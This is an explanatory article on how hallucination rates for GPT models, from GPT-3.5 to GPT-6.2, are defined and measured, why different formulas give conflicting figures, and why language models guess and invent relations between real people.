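# Hallucination Rates and Confident Fabrication Across GPT Releases

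## Hallucination, fabrication and how the rates are calculated

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false things as fact. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and its GPT models, often reports that a new model hallucinates less than the one before, usually based on an average over a large set of questions. A new model can do better on that average but worse in one domain, so a pharmacist or a music historian could get more false statements from it than from its predecessor. Finding out whether this has happened is difficult, partly because "hallucination rate" can mean any of several fractions, and two of them can differ by a factor of two on the same set of answers.

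### The releases, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when OpenAI launched it in late 2022. In September 2024 OpenAI began a second line, the o-series of reasoning models, which produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer. GPT-5 brought both kinds under one name in August 2025. The table lists the date each model became available in OpenAI's API, the interface developers use to access the models. The dates come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long software products are supported.

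| API release | Model | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Chat model for developers |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Takes images as well as text |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Cheaper, with room for much longer documents |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Text, images and audio |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Reasoning model; a preview came out in September |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | For developers; no reasoning step |
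| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Reasoning models |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Fast and reasoning models under one name |
| 12 November 2025 to 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | Six numbered updates |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's most capable broad release up to then |
| 22 and 29 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, then GPT-6.1 Sol | Further models in the GPT-6 family |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | The newest pair |

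OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. The company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. A system card describes OpenAI's safety tests of a new model, and many of the company's hallucination figures appear in these cards.

A name in the table does not always refer to one fixed model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 consists of a fast model (gpt-5-main), a slower reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking), smaller versions of both, and a router that decides which one handles a conversation. OpenAI treats gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, argue that routing, tools and interface design have become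 part of the system a user meets, which complicates comparisons between models. A model's settings can also change after release while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT, accidentally cut one of the longer settings in the same update, and restored it on 4 February.

OpenAI also retires old models. It removed GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, o1 and o4-mini from the API on 23 October 2026, and has set 11 December 2026 as the last day for GPT-5 and o3. Once a model is gone, anyone comparing it with a GPT-6 model has to use published figures or stored answers. However, OpenAI notes beside the safety results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because graders, datasets and policies change over time.

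### Hallucinations, fabrications and relations

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. For measurement, it is more useful to define a hallucination slightly more widely, as a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. An unsupported statement might be a clause that appears in a model's summary of a contract but not in the contract itself. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls such errors, where the model has a text to work from, closed-domain hallucinations, and calls false statements about the world at large open-domain hallucinations. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 beat the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding both, by 29 percentage points for closed-domain hallucinations and 19 for open-domain ones.

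A fabrication is a hallucination whose content is invented. OpenAI's staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the company's hallucination researchers, and it confidently gave three different wrong titles. When asked for his birthday, it gave three wrong dates.

A fabrication can consist of a false connection between real people or things. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists, among its examples of incorrect facts, the statement that Thomas Edison invented the internet and the claim by Google's chatbot Bard that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first images of a planet outside the solar system. Those first images exist, but the telescope did not take them.

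A relation is a stated connection between two things, such as "X was a student of Y" or "drug A inhibits enzyme B". In an invented example, a model writes that the novelist Virginia Woolf was the sister of the novelist E. M. Forster, when her sister was the painter Vanessa Bell. Woolf and Forster were both English, moved in the Bloomsbury circle and knew each other. A reader who looks up either name finds a real person of the right profession and period, and may well check no further.

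A claim like this is easier to check when written as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Virginia Woolf, sister of, E. M. Forster). Someone can then look it up on its own, whatever the quality of the paragraph around it. The order matters for many relations. For example, swapping the names in (Socrates, taught, Plato) makes a true triple false.

### Closed-book answers and answers with search

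In closed-book answering, a model relies on what it learned in training, without searching the web or reading supplied documents first. The similar term "closed-domain" means nearly the opposite, that the model has been given a text to work from. A closed-book hallucination rate describes the model alone, while a rate with search also depends on the search tool and the pages it finds, and includes other kinds of error, such as misreading a correct page.

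OpenAI tested GPT-5 both with and without browsing because ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many programs that reach the models through the API do without it. Comparisons of GPT releases often use two closed-book tests, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions on subjects from science to video games (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024). AA-Omniscience, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that the model gets no documents or tools and is told to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. An instruction like that can change how often a model declines to answer, so even two closed-book rates may have been measured under different conditions.

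### Rates for short answers

In SimpleQA, a ChatGPT model with a grading prompt compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One sample question asks which Dutch player scored a goal from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and it is also a false relation, since it credits a real footballer with a goal in a real match that he did not score. An answer that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk scored too, while admitting doubt, is also incorrect. SimpleQA's error count therefore includes a few hedged answers as well as confident falsehoods. The grader marks "I don't know" and advice to look the matter up online as not attempted, and such responses are usually called abstentions.

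Write C for the number of correct answers, W for wrong ones and A for abstentions. Four fractions follow.

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{C+W+A}\qquad\qquad \text{error rate}=\frac{W}{C+W+A}$$

$$\text{guessing rate}=\frac{W}{W+A}\qquad\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{C}{C+W}$$

The error rate is the share of all test questions that the model answers wrongly. The guessing rate excludes the questions it answered correctly and measures how often it answered the rest instead of abstaining. Precision excludes abstentions and measures how often the model's answers are correct.

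OpenAI's figures for two small reasoning models show similar accuracy but very different error rates. On SimpleQA without web access, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

| SimpleQA, closed-book | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
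| Error rate | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | 1% | 52% |
| Guessing rate | 75 / 76 ≈ 99% | 26 / 78 ≈ 33% |
| Precision | 24 / 99 ≈ 24% | 22 / 48 ≈ 46% |

The older model is slightly more accurate but does far worse on every other measure. Over the full 4,326 questions, the newer model would give about 1,100 wrong answers and the older one about 3,200. Almost all of that improvement comes from declining to answer more often, since the newer model gets, if anything, slightly fewer questions right. Accuracy alone would not show this improvement, and ranking models by accuracy rewards guessing.

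These error rates are high largely because of how OpenAI built the test. Two people had to agree independently on each answer, and most questions were included only if they had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. A 75% error rate on such a set is therefore weak evidence of how often o4-mini goes wrong on ordinary questions. The selection also biases comparisons with later models against GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, because many of the questions were chosen for those two models' mistakes. OpenAI also estimates that about 3% of the reference answers or questions are flawed.

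A model with a lower error rate can still give less reliable answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, has an error rate of 31%, compared with 40% for the full-sized gpt-5-thinking. But it answers only 11% of the questions correctly, while the larger model answers 55% correctly. Precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct, is about 26% for the small model and 58% for the large one. About three in four of the small model's answers are therefore false.

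### One name for two fractions

OpenAI and Artificial Analysis both publish a "hallucination rate" for short questions, but they calculate it differently. OpenAI's SimpleQA tables use the error rate, which is the share of all questions answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis uses the guessing rate, which it described at launch as the percentage of incorrect answers among incorrect answers and abstentions (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

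The exact formula has one more term, because AA-Omniscience has a fourth grade. Asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, where the reference answer is 24.8, a model that replies "25" is partially correct. Jackson and colleagues put these partial answers, p, in the denominator together with incorrect answers, i, and abstentions, a:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

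The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses the same definition. Partial answers lower the rate because they count in the denominator but not the numerator. In a hypothetical run with 50 correct answers, 10 partially correct, 20 incorrect and 20 abstentions, the rate is 20/50, or 40%. If partial answers were excluded, it would be 20/40, or 50%.

Published hallucination rates can mislead when they are compared directly, because the same name is used for two different formulas. OpenAI's card gives gpt-5-thinking a hallucination rate of 40% on SimpleQA, which is its error rate, the share of all questions it answered wrongly. Jackson and colleagues give GPT-5, at its high setting for reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers), a hallucination rate of 81%. This is its guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right.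 Comparing the two figures directly would wrongly suggest that an outside tester had found twice the problem that OpenAI admitted. GPT-5's accuracy in the outside test was 39%, so its wrong answers were 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking got 40% wrong and 55% right and abstained on 5%, so its guessing rate was 40/45, or about 89%. The outside test therefore shows a higher error rate than OpenAI's card (49% against 40%) but a lower guessing rate (81% against 89%).

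Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score, the Omniscience Index, which subtracts the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones, divides by the total number of questions, and multiplies by 100. Abstentions and partial answers count as zero. The same formula would give gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 and o4-mini −51 on SimpleQA. As Artificial Analysis acknowledges, a model that declined every question would score 0. That score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

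Even when the formula stays the same, a rate depends on which questions are asked. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. The company points out that the drop reflects the change in the dataset, not a decline in the models.

### How two rates can move in opposite directions

The conversions above use a simple identity, which is exact for both companies' definitions:

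$$\text{error rate}=(1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{guessing rate}$$

A model's error rate therefore depends on how much it fails to answer correctly and on how readily it answers in those cases. A new release can know much more, guess more freely about what it still does not know, and come out with fewer errors overall. Take two invented models, each with 100 questions to answer:

| Invented example | Older model | Newer model |
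|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 28 |
| Abstained | 30 | 12 |
| Error rate | 30% | 28% |
| Guessing rate | 30 / 60 = 50% | 28 / 40 = 70% |
| Precision | 40 / 70 ≈ 57% | 60 / 88 ≈ 68% |

The newer model answers 20 more questions correctly than the older one. Of the 40 it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a false answer to 28. Its developer can truthfully report fewer hallucinations, even though an outside tester who uses the guessing rate can truthfully report more.

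Which rate is more useful depends on the questions a person asks. For questions that resemble the test as a whole, it is the error rate, and the newer model's is slightly better, though it would take a statistical test to tell whether a difference of two answers in a hundred is meaningful. For questions at the edge of what the models know, few will resemble the 60 that the newer model can answer, and the guessing rate is the better guide to the rest.

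### Rates for longer answers

Most real answers run to more than a name or a date. A biography may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, and no single grade fits it. The usual method is to break the text into separate claims and check each one. For two public sets of prompts, LongFact and FActScore, the second of which asks for biographies of notable people, OpenAI had its o3 model do this in two steps. First o3 listed the factual claims in a response. Then the claims went in batches of ten to another instance of o3 with a browsing tool, which marked each as true, false or unsure. Two rates come out of work of this kind:

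$$\text{claim-level rate}=\frac{\text{false claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{response-level rate}=\frac{\text{responses with at least one false claim}}{\text{all responses}}$$

The relation between the claim-level and response-level rates depends on how the false claims are distributed. Suppose a model writes 100 responses of ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are false. The claim-level rate is 5%. If all the false claims are in five responses, the response-level rate is also 5%. If they are spread across 50 responses, the response-level rate is 50%, because half of the responses contain a false claim.

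For its tests on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, OpenAI used a narrower response-level rate. Its claim-level figure counts claims with minor or major errors, while its response-level figure counts only responses with at least one *major* incorrect claim. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these values:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
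|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The 4.8% figure for gpt-5-thinking would be much higher if it included minor errors. With seven or eight claims per response, 4.5% of them false, and errors occurring independently, nearly 30% of responses would contain at least one false claim. The real share could be well below that if errors cluster, but the chart does not show it.

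Compared with GPT-4o, o3 has a slightly lower share of incorrect claims but a slightly higher share of responses with a major error. Both gaps are small enough that chance could account for them. Reports of a change can also mislead if readers confuse relative and absolute differences. OpenAI correctly describes gpt-5-thinking's claim-level rate as 65% smaller than o3's, a fall from 12.7% to 4.5%, or 8.2 percentage points.

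The last column matters because a model can lower its response-level rate by making fewer claims. gpt-5-main makes fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o, so part of its response-level improvement may come from shorter or more cautious answers. Testers can measure what a model leaves out with recall, the share of the true facts in a reference set that appear in the model's answer. If a composer had ten known pupils and a model lists six names, four of them correct, its precision is 4/6, or 67%, and its recall is 4/10, or 40%. A model that listed only one real pupil would have 100% precision but 10% recall.

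### How an average hides a domain regression

A domain regression is a rise in errors in one subject area from one release to the next, regardless of how the average error rate changes. The average can hide it because tests, like everyday use, include far more questions on some subjects than on others. In a hypothetical test with 900 questions on common subjects and 100 on a specialised one, the specialised subject makes up only a tenth of the average.

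| Invented example | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 900 common questions | 90 (10%) | 45 (5%) |
| Errors on 100 specialised questions | 30 (30%) | 45 (45%) |
| All errors | 120 (12%) | 90 (9%) |

The average error rate falls by a quarter while the specialised rate rises by half. With these weights, the newer model could get as many as 75 of the 100 specialised questions wrong before the overall rate returned to 12%. Which model is better for a given user depends on the share *w* of their questions that is specialised. The older model's error rate is 10 + 20*w* per cent and the newer model's is 5 + 40*w* per cent. The two rates are equal at *w* = 0.25, so anyone with more than a quarter of their questions in the specialised subject was better off with the older release.

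The same calculation applies when the 10% is a type of claim. In a biography, a birth year, a place of work and the name of a teacher each count as one claim. A model could improve on years and places, get worse at naming teachers, and still have a lower claim-level rate overall.

None of this shows that any GPT release has regressed in this way, though performance does differ by subject. In the first AA-Omniscience results, the top models in the six domains came from three laboratories, and Afridi and colleagues count uneven behaviour across domains among the limitations that have persisted from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Published domain scores may not show whether a release has regressed. Artificial Analysis normalises the domain scores on its chart, so that each domain runs from the worst model tested to the best. This is convenient for choosing a model, but a model's score can fall merely because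 its competitors improved.

A higher guessing rate could cause a domain regression. Suppose the two invented models, the older with a guessing rate of 50% and the newer with 70%, both know the correct answer to only 10% of the questions in some obscure field. If each guesses there as readily as it does elsewhere, the older model's error rate in that field is 0.9 × 50%, or 45%, and the newer model's is 0.9 × 70%, or 63%. The newer model would have to raise its accuracy in the field from 10% to about 36% to do no worse than the older one, even though its average error rate is still lower. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that models guess as readily on obscure subjects as on familiar ones, which depends on why they guess.

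## Why language models guess, and why relations are easy to invent

Language models guess because of how developers train and grade them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word. In post-training, its developer turns this base model into an assistant and tries, among other things, to stop it stating falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucinations to both stages. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that the benchmarks developers use afterwards reward guessing. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. OpenAI released a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

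### From writing statements to judging them

The argument begins with a task that is easier than writing, which Kalai and colleagues call "is it valid". A program has to judge whether a plausible statement is valid. Half of the test statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are randomly chosen falsehoods. Any language model can do this task because it assigns a probability to every text it might write. It accepts statements whose probability is above a certain threshold and rejects the rest.

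Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The threshold is 1/|E|, the probability each falsehood would get if a model wrote nothing but falsehoods and chose among them evenly. The first theorem then sets a lower bound on the share of false statements the model will write:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, and err with the subscript iiv is the share of test statements it misjudges. The second term is tiny when falsehoods far outnumber truths. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, when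 δ is large, simply rescaling those probabilities would lower the training loss.

The factor of two comes from the two ways of misjudging a statement. If the model accepts a falsehood, it writes that falsehood with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the falsehood's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If it rejects a truth, it gives that truth too little probability. A calibrated model must still give statements below the 1/|E| threshold about as much total probability as the training text does, and almost all the other statements there are false, so the missing probability goes mostly to falsehoods.

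The bound can be close to the actual error rate. In an invented example, 100 people each have one true birthday and 364 false ones, and the training text mentions everyone equally often. A model has learned 50 of the birthdays and treats every date as equally likely for the other 50 people. When used as a judge, it accepts the 50 birthdays it has learned and rejects everything else, so it misjudges half of the true statements, or a quarter of the whole test. By the theorem, its error rate when generating birthdays is at least 49.7%. The actual rate is 49.9%, because the model guesses the right date for an unlearned person once in 365 attempts.

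A base model is therefore likely to make the errors that a judge would also struggle to identify. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, and OpenAI compares predicting them to labelling photographs of pets with the animals' birthdays, which even the best image classifier would fail to do.

### Facts that appear only once

A second result estimates how much a model will have missed. It builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance of seeing something new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if many facts appear exactly once in a body of text, many others probably do not appear at all.

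Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. For facts with no pattern behind them, they prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

where the second term depends on the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The "about" matters for small datasets. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms take roughly one percentage point off the bound, but with a million they take off more than twelve. The errors need not fall on the once-seen facts, which a model can memorise. They fall on the unseen facts whose number the once-seen ones help to estimate.

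Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple false relations. They trained very small models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A false record might name Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*, which Denis Villeneuve directed. As the share of once-seen facts went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. They also fine-tuned language models on short biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about those examples, cut hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. These experiments support the direction of the effect that the theory predicts, though the models were far smaller and their training data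 far tidier than OpenAI's.

Chatbots are notorious for inventing references, which the singleton rate does not easily explain. Authors publicise their work, so the typical paper appears many times online and should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that chatbots also invent references because a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles. A model can get even frequently repeated facts wrong if it stores them badly.

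### Base models and finished products

The theorems rest on simplifying assumptions: the training text contains no errors, the set of plausible statements is finite, and the questions people ask come from the same distribution as those in training. The result about once-seen facts also assumes that each answer is random, independent of the others, and can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues call the assumption about training dialogues unrealistic and expect real error rates to be higher where it fails.

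An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, also defined facts in an unusual way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in that framework is a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. A statement about a real friendship that nobody had written down would count as a hallucination.

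The bounds apply to base models, but people use GPT releases that have been through post-training. OpenAI's preprint argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would have a large δ, so the theorem would allow it an error rate of zero. The same is true of a chatbot that post-training has taught to decline. The theory therefore sets no minimum hallucination rate for GPT-5 or GPT-6, and it doesn't predict whether the next release will hallucinate more or less often. Even for their base models, calculating the bound would require the training data, which OpenAI keeps private.

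### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle remove most of these errors by teaching a model to abstain. But most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. A model that guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays would gain about three points and produce about 997 false dates.

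Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, for some t between 0 and 1. The average score for answering becomes

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when c is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Artificial Analysis's Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, has a penalty of 1.

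Penalties of this kind are old. The new proposal from Kalai and colleagues is to write the scoring rule into each question of the popular benchmarks that developers already compete on. They call this an open rubric. Of ten such benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under the grading guide for the tenth, WildBench, an honest "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

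Their account also depends on benchmark scores influencing how models turn out. They argue that developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, but they do not show this happening at any company. They do show that accuracy scores can make a method look worse even when it reduces wrong answers. They had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. Accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer ranking models by accuracy would have rejected the change. But a score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method no longer lowered accuracy and still raised the penalised score.

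The researchers also ran two smaller OpenAI models with and without a prompt that said wrong answers carried no penalty and told the model to always make its best guess.

| SimpleQA questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
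| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The instruction barely affected o4-mini, which was already answering nearly every question. It raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct. That was enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini on accuracy. The gain came from answering more questions, since the model's knowledge was the same in both runs.

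### Objections to changing the scores

According to OpenAI, larger models and search can't make a model always right, because some questions have no findable answer. Accuracy scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues think that others' work on better hallucination benchmarks has little effect while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

Choosing the penalty is harder, because a made-up capacity limit for a lift could kill someone, while a made-up expansion of an acronym does little damage. The authors answer that even an arbitrary penalty is fair if it is stated, since the model can adjust to it. They concede that people rarely give a chatbot a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to real use, and that correct, wrong and abstained are crude categories, with no good place for an answer that begins "I would guess".

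The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary on the preprint, raises the question of who would adopt the new scoring. AI companies compete on the existing leaderboards and have little reason to switch to tests that expose their models' flaws. The open rubric partly addresses this, because a company that reduces hallucinations would no longer lose accuracy points for doing so, but somebody influential has to change the leaderboards first.

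The same commentary doubts that a model can recognise every question it is unfit to answer. Its example is an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is her son. In an altered version, the mother has died in the accident, so the surgeon is the father, but some models still give a trick answer, such as a second mother. A penalty does not help if the model is confident in its mistake. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues partly supports this objection. GPT-5 and three leading models from other companies were told that they would lose 3 or 9 points for each error, and without the consistency check they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

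### Why links between names are easy to invent

The theory is about facts in general, so applying it to relations takes some inference. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs. Suppose each person has four documented links to others in the group, as a pupil, colleague, relative or rival. That makes 2,000 linked pairs, or 0.4% of all pairs. With ten thousand people and four links each, there are almost 50 million pairs, and the linked share falls to 0.04%. Many real links will also appear in only one obituary or programme note, and others in no document at all. Relations of this kind therefore have both of the conditions that produce errors in the theory, many possible wrong answers and many facts seen only once.

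But the type of link is easy to predict. Biographies of composers usually name a teacher, often an older musician who worked in the same city. That pattern appears thousands of times in the training data, so a model can learn it well while learning little about who taught whom. Relations differ from birthdays because some wrong answers are more likely than others. If period, city and instrument narrow 999 candidates to five, a guess will be right about one time in five, and the wrong guesses will be names that most readers would believe.

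Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their setting, a model has seen every fact, any claim it hasn't seen counts as false, and its only limit is memory. They prove that when facts are rare among plausible claims, the most efficient use of limited memory is to give every fact high confidence and give some falsehoods the same confidence. Small models they trained on random strings, and larger ones they fine-tuned on book identification numbers, showed the same tendency.

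In the simplest case of their formula, a model accepts every true link and a share ε of the false ones, using log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per true link. For the thousand people, accepting 1% of the false links takes 6.6 bits per true link and leaves 4,975 false links that look as good as the 2,000 true ones. Reducing the number of false links tenfold takes another 3.3 bits per true link. A stricter threshold for answering does not avoid the trade-off, because the model then also rejects some true links. This account would also explain errors about well-documented facts, which the once-seen theory does not.

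The kind of relation seems to matter too. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models 200 questions about made-up subjects for each of 15 relations. They call a relation linear if one fixed calculation roughly converts the model's internal representation of any subject into that of the matching object. The models invented answers more often for the more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. When asked which country the nonexistent Tedoso Hall is in, one model answered the United States. For real subjects, wrong answers about linear relations were also more often of the right type, such as a real country or company.

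Their results complicate the argument from pairs. In their published examples, a company's chief executive and a person's father are less linear relations than a landmark's country or a product's maker. Models would then be somewhat more likely to decline questions about people's relations, and more likely to invent a person when they do answer. One model named the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father as "Salomon Menuhin", but the judging model found no real person by that name. The study is correlational, and the relations people ask about in specialised fields may not follow the same pattern. Scidonia's *Ghost Entities* reports that when GPT-5.4 extracted relations and entities from a supplied text, 11.5% of the relations had no support in the text, compared with under 2% of the entities.

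### Familiar names and missing facts

Neither theory explains how a model comes to answer or decline at a given moment. In 2025 interpretability researchers at Anthropic, who study the internal workings of neural networks, found part of a mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features leads the model to say that it can't answer. These are active by default whenever a user asks something, but features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Claude answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise. When the researchers artificially strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

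The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without any intervention when asked about a less famous researcher. The model invented a relation between a real person and a real work, partly because it recognised the person.

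The Anthropic researchers had to use unusually strong interventions to get clear effects, and strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found similar signals in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). Some components of the models' internal activity responded to known basketball players, films, cities and songs, and others responded to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the smaller Gemma decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "known" component made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

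They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between. This leaves a gap in the evidence on relations, because those are the names for which a model is most likely to recognise a person but lack a fact about them. Neither study examined a GPT model, and OpenAI's models may handle unfamiliar names differently.

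If GPT models do work in a similar way, they should abstain most often on names they don't recognise and guess most often on names they recognise but know little about. An obscure field full of unfamiliar names could then be safer than a moderately well-known one. A question that links two familiar names, such as whether one composer taught another, would be especially risky.

### How an update could make one domain worse

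Four changes could each lower a model's average error rate while raising its error rate in one subject. The evidence for them comes from theory, small models, or single models given different instructions. None of it comes from comparing two GPT releases in the same subject.

A developer might train a new release on only some subjects, adding medical and legal text but leaving music history as it was. Answers about music history would get worse only if the new training displaced older knowledge or taught a habit of answering that spread to other subjects. Displacement is plausible, since Guo and Li argue that random facts compete with language and reasoning for a limited amount of memory, and OpenAI's preprint cites experiments in which fine-tuning a model on new facts first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. The effect of Miao and Kearns' repeated examples also shows that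 the mix of training data can alter hallucination even when the architecture stays the same. A tester could check for displacement by making both releases answer every question in the field. If the newer one gets at least as many right, it has not lost knowledge, and the extra errors have another source.

**Greater willingness to answer.** This explanation has the most direct evidence, because a single instruction more than tripled GPT-5-mini's errors. As the earlier example with guessing rates of 50% and 70% shows, a release that answers more readily can improve on average and still get more wrong in a field where it has learned nothing new. Greater willingness can be the cause only if the guessing rate in that field has risen, meaning that the newer model abstains on a smaller share of the questions it can't answer correctly.

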